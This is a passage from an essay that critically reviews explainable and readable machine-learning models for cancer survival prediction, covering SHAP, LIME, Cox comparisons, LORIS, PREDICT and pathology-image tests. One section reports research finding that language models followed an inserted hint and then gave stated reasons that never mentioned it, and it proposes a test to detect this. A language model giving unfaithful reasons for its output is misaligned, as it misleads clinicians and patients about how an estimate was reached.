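Poorhasani and Iancu (2026), in *Stage-Specific Cancer Survival Prediction Enriched by Explainable Machine Learning*, applied SHAP and LIME to models of five-year survival in colorectal, stomach and liver cancer. The models' inputs, taken from an American cancer registry, included the type of surgery, radiotherapy and marital status. Poorhasani and Iancu overstate their results when they say these support personalised treatment planning. If a model predicts worse survival for patients who had no operation, SHAP will correctly attribute part of the predicted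 risk to "no surgery". But surgeons often don't operate on patients who are too ill to survive an operation, so this share doesn't measure the effect of surgery, just as the Rotterdam model's weight for hormonal treatment didn't measure the effect of that treatment. Poorhasani and Iancu warn that misreading SHAP and LIME could have serious consequences for patients.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

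Rudin's more basic objection is that if an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be the same model in a simpler form, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group a patient is in.

Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce the predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of the COMPAS score and found that race mattered. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may not use race. Similarly, an explanation of a cancer model could credit tumour size when the model uses only affected nodes, because the two are correlated.

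The argument works well against LIME, which replaces the black box with a simpler model, but less well against SHAP. The shares of 14, 10 and 6 are exactly what SHAP's definition requires, and they can't be used to predict the result for any other patient, so they are incomplete rather than false. The three-input model makes eight different predictions, too many for three numbers to represent. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which seems the right name for SHAP values. A doctor who saw "summary" on the chart would be less likely to treat the values as the model's reasoning.

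### One patient or many?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against using explanations to justify a decision about one patient. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense in a particular case, so they have to rely on intuition. If a heatmap highlights the tumour, the doctor assumes that the network recognised the tumour, but it may have responded to something else in the same place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind a study of heatmaps, as saying that they are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

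Ghassemi does see a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Developers can look at thousands of explanations together and follow up anything odd with further tests.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself, while a doctor can judge whether a glucose level or body mass index ought to matter. They add that clinicians already weigh conflicting test results and can treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also defends these methods against the criticism that they only approximate the black box.

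An explanation can help a doctor catch a prediction that relies on a bad input. If a large share of a patient's predicted risk comes from a blood test that her doctor knows the laboratory got wrong, the doctor has a good reason to correct the value and run the model again. But an explanation that looks sensible gives little reason to trust the prediction, because SHAP divides up wrong predictions in the same way as right ones. The shares also depend on the baseline and on how the software handles correlated inputs. Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions in practice has to be tested in experiments.

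Post-hoc explanations are easiest to defend when they are used to find faults in a model. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can discard a clinically implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. If an explanation attributes a large share of a prediction to the brand of the scanner or the hospital that supplied the record, developers can remove that input and see what happens, and it doesn't matter much whether the share is 14 points or 20.

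Researchers can also use explanations to form hypotheses. Ladbury and colleagues describe a prostate cancer study that used SHAP to look for patterns across many patients. The share of biopsy samples containing cancer mattered little for survival when the Gleason score, a measure of how abnormal the tumour looks, was 7 or less. For scores of 8 or more, a cut-off of 70% separated outcomes best, whereas doctors normally use 50%. This finding shouldn't change anyone's treatment yet, but other researchers can test it on new patients with an ordinary regression.

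### Explanations written by a language model

Language models such as ChatGPT can turn SHAP values into a paragraph that a patient can read. The paragraph keeps all the weaknesses of the values and can add new ones. For example, given a share of 14 points for nodes, a language model might write, "Your affected lymph nodes raise your risk from 26% to 40%." This is wrong because the three-input model predicts 20% without affected nodes. A doctor who has the numbers and can run the prognostic model can catch the mistake.

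An explanation is harder to check when the language model also produces the risk estimate. Its stated reasons are more text from the same network, and they may not describe how it reached the estimate. When researchers added a hint towards one answer to general questions, language models often followed the hint and then gave reasons that never mentioned it. Cancer prognosis may differ from those questions, but a hospital could run a similar test by changing one fact in a patient's notes, such as her marital status, and asking again. If the estimate changes and the stated reasons never mention marital status, those reasons are not faithful.

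## Does a readable model predict less accurately?

A readable model usually predicts only slightly less accurately, as long as the inputs fit in a table, such as age, tumour size, blood tests and a few routine genetic results. In large studies, the best machine-learning models tend to beat a Cox model by 0.01 or 0.02 on the C-index, and sometimes they don't beat it at all. This doesn't apply to models that use scans or data on thousands of genes.

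### Two reviews that seem to disagree

Two systematic reviews from late 2025 reached seemingly opposite conclusions. *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction* (Huang, Bazzazzadehgan et al., 2025) found 21 observational studies of cancer survival and pooled seven of them. The average difference in AUC or C-index was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.03). The review calls this a standardised difference, which would normally be in standard deviations rather than points of AUC, but it is small either way. The review concluded that machine learning was no better than Cox regression. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (O'Donnell, Cronin et al., 2025) covered 196 studies and concluded that machine learning predicted better in almost all cancer types.

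Part of the conflict comes from differences in which studies were included. Huang and colleagues pooled only studies that gave a confidence interval, which excluded those that report only a single score for each model. O'Donnell and colleagues did not require one. They compared C-indexes for overall survival from 39 studies, grouped by cancer type, without pooling them.

Counting winners in this way favours machine learning when a study compares several machine-learning methods with one Cox model. If a study compared five such methods with one Cox model and all six were equally good, a machine-learning method would still come first 83% of the time. That is close to the result in another review, *Application of machine learning in predicting survival outcomes involving real-world data*, where 15 of the 17 studies that included a Cox model (88%) reported that machine learning did better.

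O'Donnell and colleagues also count regularised Cox models as machine learning. These are Cox models fitted with a penalty that shrinks the weights, often to zero, and a doctor can read them as easily as any other Cox formula. So some of the comparisons in which machine learning predicted more accurately were between two readable formulas.

The most useful figures in their review come from a 2021 study by Shengqiang Chi and colleagues, which had enough patients for chance to matter little. It tried four machine-learning methods on each cancer:

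| Cancer | Patients | Cox | Best of four | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 154,401 | 0.791 | 0.809 | 0.764 |
| Prostate | 181,249 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.783 |
| Lung | 28,927 | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.690 |
| Colorectal | 11,098 | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.753 |

The gains range from 0.005 to 0.021, all within Huang and colleagues' confidence interval, so the two reviews hardly conflict here. Huang and colleagues could not show that machine learning is better, but because their interval reaches 0.03, they could not show that it is equal either. In the table, a poor choice of machine-learning method lowers accuracy about as much as a good choice raises it.

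### Where the large gains come from

Smaller studies report much bigger differences. In one that O'Donnell and colleagues list, the best method scored 0.862 on 499 patients with thyroid cancer, and Cox regression scored 0.577. But the same study's Cox model scored 0.493 on 367 melanoma patients, which is slightly worse than chance and makes the model unfit for clinical use. It most likely had far too many inputs for so few deaths, which is known to make ordinary Cox regression unreliable.

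The C-index of Cox regression can also depend heavily on who fits the model. Two of the listed studies each had 502 patients with brain tumours, probably the same people. One reported a C-index of 0.676 and the other 0.596, a difference four times the largest gain in the table above.

Even a competently fitted Cox model is a weak benchmark if it assumes a straight-line effect for every input. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* covers ten articles in which researchers simulated patients with known risks and tested which methods recovered those risks. In eight of the articles, some inputs had curved effects or effects that changed over time. In none of the eight did the researchers include those effects in the Cox model, although a statistician who suspected them could have done so.

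On data from the German breast cancer trial, SurvKAN scored 0.681 and a Cox model with straight lines scored 0.641. The Rotterdam model, which has curves for age and nodes, scored 0.658, even though it was built on data from another country. The comparison is rough because the test patients were not identical, but the Cox model's straight lines seem to account for a good part of SurvKAN's lead.

Testing a model on data used to build it also favors the more flexible method, because that method can fit more of the chance patterns in the data. O'Donnell and colleagues found 11 studies that reported results only for the patients used to build the model. Another nine chose their inputs using all patients' outcomes, including the test patients', and 13 more may have done so. Only 39 of the 196 studies tested a model on patients from elsewhere.

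O'Donnell and colleagues also noticed that the new method a study was introducing usually scored best. They suspect bias, because people tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Benchmark studies, which compare existing methods, should be less biased. The review mentions two, one on cancer and one on other data. In both, Cox models did about as well as the more complex methods tested, which did not include deep learning.

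A 2018 study of 128,061 patients with colorectal cancer reported 0.898 for its machine-learning model and 0.731 for Cox regression. With so many patients, chance can't explain a gap that large. But I think a flaw in the comparison is more likely than a real gain, because the best models in two other large colorectal studies reached only 0.782 and 0.824.

### Six inputs against sixteen

The best-documented case of a simple model matching a complex one comes from immunotherapy. Immune checkpoint drugs release a brake on the immune system so that it can attack a tumour, but most patients don't respond to them. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had built RF16, a random forest of 1,000 trees with 16 inputs, to predict who would. *LORIS robustly predicts patient outcomes with immune checkpoint blockade therapy* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether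 a simpler model could make the same prediction.

They collected data on 2,881 treated patients with 18 types of cancer, of whom 29% had responded. They trained their general models on 964 patients treated at the New York hospital between 2015 and 2017, and kept back the 515 treated there in 2018. They tried 20 models, including three logistic regressions, three random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. None did better than a logistic regression with six inputs. XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and a two-layer neural network did about as well. Giving the regression all 16 inputs didn't improve it.

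The resulting score, LORIS, is a readable formula:

S = 0.0371 × mutations + 0.5382 × albumin − 0.033 × NLR + 0.0049 × age − 0.8775 × earlier treatment + cancer type − 2.0886

LORIS = 1/(1 + exp(−S))

"Mutations" is the number of mutations per million letters of the tumour's DNA, albumin is a blood protein, and NLR is the ratio of two kinds of white blood cell. "Earlier treatment" is 1 if the patient has already had chemotherapy or a targeted drug. The cancer type adds between −1.12 (pancreatic) and 0.55 (oesophageal).

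For a 64-year-old with melanoma, no earlier treatment, 21 mutations, an albumin of 4.8 and an NLR of 4.7, S is 1.42 and LORIS is 0.81. Chang and colleagues put this patient's chance of response at 64%, but a doctor who calculated the score correctly could still misread it as an 81% chance. They had weighted the training data so that responders counted as much in total as the far more numerous non-responders, which raises every score. A score of 0.5 means a roughly average chance of response, or about 28%, and a score of 0.70 means an even chance.

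RF16 fitted the training patients better than LORIS did, but it fell behind on the 515 later ones. Chang and colleagues also built a forest with the same six inputs as LORIS, and its AUCs show the same pattern:

| Patients | LORIS | Six-input forest |
|---|---|---|
| 964 used for training | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 515 treated later at the same hospital | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 453 others from the same hospital | 0.70 | 0.66 |

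The forest is clearly ahead in the first row, but on the 515 later patients the two models are practically tied, since the margin of error on each AUC is about ±0.05. The paper highlights a lead of up to 39% over the forest, but that figure comes from 35 patients, only five of whom responded. The researchers had no albumin or NLR values for this group and used averages instead.

Chang and colleagues could not test RF16, the large forest, at other hospitals because those hospitals had not recorded many of its 16 inputs. They could compare it with LORIS only at the hospital where it was developed. LORIS predicted better there, but RF16's accuracy elsewhere is unknown. A model that uses a few commonly recorded inputs is easier to test at other hospitals, as well as easier to read.

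LORIS estimates whether a tumour will shrink on immunotherapy, so it isn't a prognostic model in the usual sense. It also ranks patients by survival, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 at different times after immunotherapy. Among 841 patients who had other treatments, the AUCs were only 0.60 to 0.61. Chang and colleagues conclude that the score mostly reflects response to immunotherapy rather than general outlook. That is plausible, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and a score usually does worse on patients unlike those it was built for. Researchers would have to apply the score in a randomised trial to know who gains more from immunotherapy than from chemotherapy.

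*Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy for cancer using routine blood tests* (Yoo, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025) describes SCORPIO, a machine-learning system that uses routine blood tests and clinical data and needs no gene sequencing. The researchers trained it on 1,628 patients and tested it on far more people than LORIS has been tested on, including 4,447 from ten international trials and 1,159 from another New York health system. In two test groups from the hospital where it was developed, its median AUC for survival between 6 and 30 months was about 0.76. For benefit from the drug, defined as the tumour shrinking or staying stable for a long time, its AUC was 0.71 in one group and 0.64 in the other.

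SCORPIO and LORIS can't be ranked on these figures, because the patients and the definitions of benefit differ. Both teams compared their model with the mutation count, which is easy to beat. Its AUC for survival was 0.50 and 0.54 in SCORPIO's two groups. The two papers share five authors, so neither team would be an independent judge of the other's model. *Artificial intelligence for optimization of immunotherapy*, a review that repeats LORIS's published results, still describes the field as lacking a reliable and accurate tool for predicting response.

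### Rivals to PREDICT

PREDICT is a harder opponent than a Cox model that someone fitted for the occasion. Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five Year Survival Prognostic Models*, compared version 3 with a random survival forest and XGBoost, using a trial of 7,563 postmenopausal women with hormone-sensitive breast cancer. They also refitted PREDICT itself, keeping its equations but adjusting 26 of its numbers to suit the trial. They then tested all four models on an American cancer registry and on TEAM, a trial that ran in several countries. The five-year AUCs were:

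| | Original trial | American registry | TEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT version 3 | 0.738 | 0.765 | 0.701 |
| PREDICT, refitted | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.707 |
| Random survival forest | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.648 |
| XGBoost | 0.802 | 0.759 | 0.661 |

In the original trial, XGBoost beat PREDICT by 0.064 but beat the refitted formula by only 0.003. Nearly all of its advantage over PREDICT therefore came from being trained on local patients, and a readable formula could be fitted to them too. On new patients, the refitted formula did best in both places.

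The calibration results were partly similar. In the original trial, PREDICT's five-year estimates were wrong by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Refitting PREDICT cut this error to 0.5 points. The forest's error was 0.6, and XGBoost was no better than the original PREDICT. In TEAM, however, the original PREDICT was the best calibrated of the four, with an average error of 3.4 points compared with 7.9 for the refitted version. Fitting a model closely to one group of patients can make its predictions worse for another, whether or not the model is readable.

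The one advantage of the tree models, the forest and XGBoost, was that they could handle missing data. PREDICT gave no valid estimate for about a quarter of the women in the original trial because their records lacked an input it needs. (The figures above for the original trial cover only women whom PREDICT could score, but those for the other two groups may include women it could not.) This advantage matters more for old records than in a clinic, where a doctor can usually look up the missing information. The trial was also an imperfect test of PREDICT because the researchers had to guess several of its inputs, such as HER2 status, which they guessed from the drugs a woman had received.

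In pancreatic cancer, a single decision tree that fits on a page predicted one-year survival almost as well as XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.638 compared with 0.654. Neither model performed well, and the tree's advantage over chance was about a tenth smaller than XGBoost's.

A breast cancer study published in November 2026 looks more favourable to machine learning. Chen (2026) trained XGBoost on 861 patients to predict survival without recurrence and tested it on 304 patients from an American database. Its C-index on the test patients was 0.750 (confidence interval 0.654 to 0.843). Chen reports a gain over Cox regression, measured by a net reclassification index of 0.311. For patients whose cancer returned, this index is the share whose predicted risk rose with XGBoost minus the share whose risk fell. The reverse difference for the other patients is then added.

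Exaggerated predictions can score well on this index. Suppose a Cox model correctly gives 100 women a 30% risk and another 100 women a 10% risk, and a second model gives the same groups 50% and 2%. The second model ranks the women no better, and its risks are wrong. Of the 40 women who relapse, it gives 30 a higher risk than the Cox model does and 10 a lower one. Of the 160 who don't, it gives 90 a lower risk and 70 a higher one. The index is still 0.50 + 0.125, or about 0.63, twice what Chen reports. XGBoost may well be the better model in Chen's data, but this index can't show that. A difference in AUC, together with a calibration curve for each model, would be much better evidence.

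### Why a simple model often keeps up

Rudin, who argues against black boxes, offers a reason for results like these. With data from only a few hundred or a few thousand patients, many quite different models will predict about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely at least one is simple. Developers should therefore look for a simple model before they settle for a black box.

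When outcomes depend partly on chance, more models predict nearly as well as the best one. Two women can have the same age, tumour features and lymph node status but different outcomes, and no model that uses only those facts can tell them apart. Once a model has captured the main trends, much of the remaining variation is random, so adding complexity improves predictions little. In cancer prognosis from tables of clinical data, for example, the C-index often stays below 0.8 whatever the method.

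This argument is only about what is likely, so it doesn't prove that a particular dataset has a simple, accurate model. Even if a thousand models predict well, they could all be complicated. The only way to find out is to search, and a method such as RiskSLIM can at least show when no points score of a given size will do better than the one it has found.

Rudin's argument should fail when the effect of one input depends heavily on others. In the earlier example of the protein and the hormone receptors, a formula that adds up the two facts has an AUC of 0.50, and adding one term for their combination raises it to 0.71. But a disease with hundreds of such reversals would need a formula too long to read. The argument is also weaker for images.

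Large datasets weaken it too, because they can reveal differences between models that a small study could miss. With 154,401 breast cancer patients, a gap of 0.018 is probably real. Developers can also make a model too simple, as with AgentScore's cancer checklist, which did worse than an ordinary logistic regression.

Having many good models also has a drawback for readable ones, because equally good models can disagree about the same patient, as the two FasterRisk scores for breast lesions did.

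### What a gain of 0.02 is worth

An AUC doesn't show how many patients would get better treatment. Net benefit comes closer, because it counts the decisions a model would lead to:

net benefit = (relapsing patients treated − w × other patients treated) / all patients

Here "relapsing" means that the cancer would return without treatment. The weight w depends on the risk at which doctor and patient would choose treatment. If they would choose chemotherapy at a risk of 20% or more, they accept four unnecessary treatments for each relapsing patient they treat, so w is 20/80, or 0.25.

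Suppose 200 of 1,000 women will relapse without chemotherapy. A readable formula has an AUC of 0.75 and a black box has 0.77, and both are well calibrated. If the scores of the women who relapse and of those who don't follow bell curves of equal width, the results are:

| | Relapsing women treated | Other women treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Formula, AUC 0.75 | 137 | 253 | 0.074 |
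| Black box, AUC 0.77 | 140 | 241 | 0.080 |
| Black box, AUC 0.77, odds twice too high | 176 | 445 | 0.065 |

For every 1,000 women, using the black box means that three more who would relapse get chemotherapy and 12 others avoid it. If chemotherapy prevents a third of relapses, there is one fewer relapse. A gain of 0.01 would bring about half as much benefit. The benefit would be hardly noticeable at one hospital, but a country that treats tens of thousands of women a year might reasonably want it.

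The black box in the last row still ranks patients better than the formula, but it predicts twice the true odds of relapse for everyone, so a woman with a true risk of 11% appears to have 20%. Doctors who followed it would give chemotherapy to 192 more women who didn't need it than doctors who used the formula, and its net benefit would be lower than the formula's. A formula with the same fault would do just as badly. Similarly, version 3.0 of PREDICT changed many women's treatment category while hardly improving the ranking.

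A hospital choosing between two models whose AUCs differ by 0.02 should therefore first check the calibration of both on its own patients. Published studies offer little help with this, since only a quarter of the 196 that O'Donnell and colleagues reviewed assessed calibration, and six reported net benefit.

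## What happens when the prediction comes from images or many genes?

Readable formulas work well when the inputs fit in a table, but a scanned microscope slide often contains more than a billion pixels, too many for a short formula. Developers can make parts of the calculation readable, or they can leave it as a black box and rely on clinical trials to show that it works. A black-box test for prostate cancer has gained official acceptance through such trials.

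### Why pixels and genes are different

Clinicians can interpret the weight on albumin in LORIS because albumin is the same substance in every patient. A pixel has no such fixed meaning, since shifting the tissue a millimetre to the left on the slide may make pixel number 400 million show fat instead of tumour without changing the patient's outlook. The useful information is in patterns, such as crowded nuclei, that can appear anywhere on the slide and at any angle, and recognising them takes many layers of calculation.

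*Multi-modal AI for comprehensive breast cancer prognostication*, published in May 2026 by Witowski, Zeng and colleagues, describes a test that cuts each slide into about 8,000 to 16,000 square patches. Kestrel, a network with 303 million weights, turns each patch into 1,024 numbers, none of which has a name. Its developers trained it on 400 million unlabelled patches, largely by rewarding it for giving matching numbers to different crops of the same patch. Further models combine the numbers into one risk score.

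Genes are easier to work with than images, because each measurement has a fixed meaning. The Oncotype DX formula uses 16 cancer genes and fits on one line. The hard part is choosing the genes. A study may measure 20,000 genes in a few hundred patients, and many genes rise and fall together, so many different short lists predict about equally well. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) found that over 90% of random sets of more than 100 genes were significantly associated with patients' outcomes. A gene formula can therefore be readable and predict outcomes even if its genes reveal very little about the disease.

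### Measuring features a pathologist can name

The Nottingham Prognostic Index has always depended on an image, because a pathologist grades the tumour by looking at a slide. The pathologist scores how far the cells still form glands, how abnormal the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing, then adds the three scores to determine the grade. Clinicians can read the formula because the pathologist has already converted the image into a numerical grade.

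Software can do the same job in three steps. A neural network outlines every nucleus and labels each region as tumour, connective tissue, fat or immune cells. An ordinary program then measures features a pathologist could name, such as average nucleus size or the number of immune cells per square millimetre. Finally, a statistician fits a simple model, such as a Cox model, to those measurements.

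Amgad, Hodge and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *A population-level digital histologic biomarker for enhanced prognosis of invasive breast cancer*. Their score predicted survival better than pathologists' grading, largely because it included features of the connective tissue and immune cells, which grading leaves out. The developers could see where the improvement came from because the features could be named.

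The outlining network is still a black box, but a pathologist can check its outlines against the slide. For example, if the formula subtracts 0.2 from the log hazard for every 100 immune cells per square millimetre, and the network counts 300 where the pathologist counts 100, the log hazard will be 0.4 too low and the predicted hazard a third too low. She can then correct the count and recalculate the hazard.

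The design can use only features that someone thought to measure. Witowski and colleagues left such features out because they wanted the network to find useful patterns on its own.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model also bases its prediction on named features, but a network estimates them directly from the image, without outlining or counting anything. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), using knee X-rays among other images. For the X-rays, the network first estimated concepts such as bone spurs, and a second stage used only those estimates to grade the arthritis. Borra and colleagues list this design as one way to build interpretability into cancer imaging.

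For a tumour slide, the developers would first choose the concepts and have pathologists label each one on many slides. They would then train the network to reproduce the labels and fit a simple formula to its estimates. Here is an example with invented weights, where each concept gets a score from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

| Concept | Weight | Network's score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
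| Dead tissue | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Very abnormal nuclei | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Many immune cells | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| **Hazard relative to a slide with none of these** | | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The pathologist saw many immune cells, so she changed the third score, which lowered the predicted hazard by about a third. Pathologists can't correct a prediction this way with a heatmap.

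She still can't see how the network arrived at 0.1. Less obviously, a concept score may reflect more than its name suggests. If the developers train both stages together, the network can improve its predictions by raising the "dead tissue" score slightly whenever it detects some other bad sign, perhaps even the colour of a particular hospital's stain. The formula still looks sensible, but the score no longer measures only dead tissue. Researchers call this leakage. Training the stages separately and rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduces it, but usually makes the predictions less accurate. Predictions are also less accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something important.

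### Comparing a tumour with stored examples

Doctors often judge a new patient by comparison with earlier ones, and prototype models imitate this. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one called FeatProto in *Multimodal Feature Prototype Learning for Interpretable and Discriminative Cancer Survival Prediction*. It takes an existing survival network that combines slides and gene data and removes the last layer, so that the network outputs a list of numbers for each patient. The developers divide survival time into intervals, each treated as a risk class. For every class, they store the patients closest to the class average, plus a few less typical ones. The program then compares a new patient with the stored patients and assigns her to the class she most resembles.

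The similarity between two lists a and b, each with D numbers, is

S(a, b) = 1 / (1 + (1/D) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|ᵐ)

For example, suppose m = 2 and a new patient's list is (0.8, 0.6, 0). One stored patient, who died early, has the list (0.6, 0.8, 0), and another, who lived for years, has (0, 0.6, 0.8). The new patient's similarity is 0.97 to the first and 0.70 to the second, so the new patient goes into the high-risk class.

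A doctor can follow this arithmetic without learning what the first number measures or why 0.8 is close to 0.6. The similarity score is also easy to misread. FeatProto scales the lists to a standard length when it builds the library. If it does the same for new patients and each list has 256 numbers, two patients with exactly opposite lists would still score 0.985. This would not change the ranking of the stored examples, but a score of 0.985 would not show that two patients are alike.

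The stored examples also stop matching real patients during training, because FeatProto repeatedly replaces a typical prototype with a mixture of its old value and a new patient's features. If the old value keeps 90% of the weight each time, the original patient's features make up only about 35% of the prototype after ten updates. The library links each prototype to source data, but the linked slide may no longer represent the prototype well.

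Censoring is also a problem. Jiang and colleagues assign patients to classes by their observed survival time. Taken literally, this description puts a woman who left the study alive after one year in the same class as women who died within a year.

*Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability* (Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues, 2026) presents DIMAFx, which uses prototypes of tissue rather than whole patients. The model groups similar patches of the slide and records how common each group is. A pathologist examined and named the groups. The model takes in gene data as pathways, which are sets of genes with a known function, such as the response to oestrogen. A network then models how tissue and pathways interact, and SHAP divides the prediction into contributions from these features.

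Some of the results make clinical sense, such as a weak oestrogen response raising the predicted risk of dying of breast cancer. The tissue names are less helpful. The pathologist labelled two of the five most influential groups just "tumor", but within the same group, patches from high-risk patients looked more abnormal than those from low-risk patients. The model seems to be responding to something like grade, which isn't part of the name.

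### Do these designs predict well?

Combining several kinds of data can improve accuracy. Borra and colleagues cite a throat cancer model combining scans and slides that reached a C-index of 0.81, higher than models using one source. Eijpe and colleagues tested DIMAFx on breast, bladder, lung and kidney cancers, where it matched or outperformed less interpretable networks. They conclude that such models can overcome the trade-off between performance and explainability.

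Their breast cancer results are a reason for caution. Among the 928 patients, a Cox model that used only age and sex came second to a version of DIMAFx that used only slides, and ahead of every model that combined slides with genes. This ranking used an adjusted C-index, which gives more weight to late deaths. When many patients leave a study early, most of the deaths that researchers observe are early ones, and these dominate the ordinary C-index. Eijpe and colleagues suspect that the combined models had overfitted the early deaths.

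That Cox model was also a very weak baseline because it left out tumour size, lymph nodes and grade, which the Nottingham index has used since the 1980s. The study shows that a partly readable network can match other networks, but not that it predicts better than a formula an oncologist already has.

### How a black box gained acceptance

The ArteraAI Prostate Test uses scanned biopsy slides and the patient's age, tumour stage, Gleason score and PSA, a blood protein that tends to rise in prostate cancer. A neural network turns patches of the slides into numbers that don't correspond to named features, then combines them with the clinical data. Doctors see the result but can't follow the calculation.

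Unlike most teams, its developers had access to biopsy slides from patients whose outcomes were known before the slides were scanned. American researchers had kept the slides from large randomised trials of radiotherapy they ran in the 1990s and 2000s. In *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (2022), Esteva, Feng and colleagues used data from 5,654 men in five of these trials, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. On men held back from training, their models discriminated 9.2% to 14.6% better than the standard American risk groups. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain on an AUC of 0.70 would give 0.77.

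That is a much bigger gain than the 0.01 or 0.02 typical of tabular data, but the comparison overstates the network's advantage. Sorting men into a few risk groups discards information that a Cox model with the same clinical facts would keep.

Ross, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then tested the prognostic score on 318 men with high-risk cancer from another trial, in *External Validation of a Digital Pathology-based Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Architecture in the NRG/RTOG 9902 Phase 3 Trial*. The hazard of distant metastasis was 2.33 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in the score.

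A second model is designed to identify which men with prostate cancer benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. Hormone therapy makes radiotherapy more effective for some men but has unpleasant side effects. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built the model and tested it on a trial they had not used for training, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy.

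| Men in the trial | Number | Hazard ratio for distant metastasis with hormones (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,594 | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90) |
| Model predicts benefit | 543 | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Model predicts no benefit | 1,051 | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |

Hormone therapy was assigned at random, so these ratios measure the effect of treatment. The difference between the second and third rows is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The last interval is wide, though, so some men in that group may still benefit.

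The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many American oncologists follow, included the test in its 2024 prostate cancer guidelines. In the summer of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ArteraAI Prostate as software for estimating long-term outcomes in prostate cancer that has not spread. The FDA used its De Novo route, for new kinds of device with no approved predecessor. The authorisation covers prognosis, so it is not an endorsement of the hormone therapy model.

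Neither body needed a formula that a doctor could read. The evidence still lacks a test of the score in use, since no doctor in the original trials chose a treatment because of it.

### A breast cancer test without a randomised trial

Witowski and colleagues' breast cancer test has a similar design but weaker evidence. Alongside the slide, it uses eight clinical facts, including age, tumour and node stage, and receptor status. Its final step is actually a readable formula:

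score = ½ × clinical score + ½ × pathology score

If a doctor knew that a patient had scored 0.2 on the clinical half and 0.6 on the pathology half, they could see that the slide contributed most of the combined score of 0.4. But they still couldn't see how each half was calculated, because many boosted tree models produce the clinical score, and Kestrel and other networks produce the pathology score. The combined score is also not a percentage risk.

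The developers trained the test on 4,659 patients and evaluated it on 3,502 others from five separate groups. Of those 3,502 patients, 279 had a recurrence. The C-index was 0.71 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.75), and the hazard of recurrence was 3.63 times as high for each 0.2 increase in the score. The C-index was also 0.71 among the 230 patients with triple-negative cancer, which lacks both hormone receptors and HER2 and has no recommended prognostic test, though only 33 of them had a recurrence.

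Three of the groups, with 858 women in all, also had Oncotype DX scores:

| Patients from | Number | AI test, C-index | Oncotype DX, C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmanos | 168 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Basel | 269 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Chicago | 421 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pooled | 858 | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.74) | 0.61 (0.49 to 0.73) |

Oncotype DX performed better in the largest group, and the pooled intervals overlap heavily because only 67 of these women had a recurrence. Witowski, Zeng and colleagues called the AI test "more accurate" than Oncotype DX in a 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the published paper, they claim only "numerically higher discrimination", which is fairer, but they still describe the test's accuracy as higher in one of the paper's headings.

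The paper also notes that gene tests are often no more accurate than simple models based on clinical facts, so beating a gene test would not prove that a slide adds anything to those facts. The better evidence is that the pathology score still predicted recurrence after adjustment for Oncotype DX and the clinical inputs. *Multimodal histopathologic models stratify hormone receptor-positive early breast cancer* (Boehm, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) directly compares an image-based model, Orpheus, with a leading nomogram, which is a readable tool. Orpheus identified women with a high Oncotype DX score with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for the nomogram. The gap is substantial, but predicting another test's result is easier to justify as a way to save money than as prognosis.

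The AI test would have changed the risk category of 666 of the 858 women. All 526 with an intermediate Oncotype DX score would have moved, 423 to low risk and 103 to high risk. It is unknown whether those 423 could safely skip chemotherapy. Witowski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested prognosis only, but expect randomised data to show that high scorers benefit more from treatment. The developers of the prostate test had randomised data, but for the breast cancer test this greater benefit is still a hypothesis.

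### Survival from a photograph

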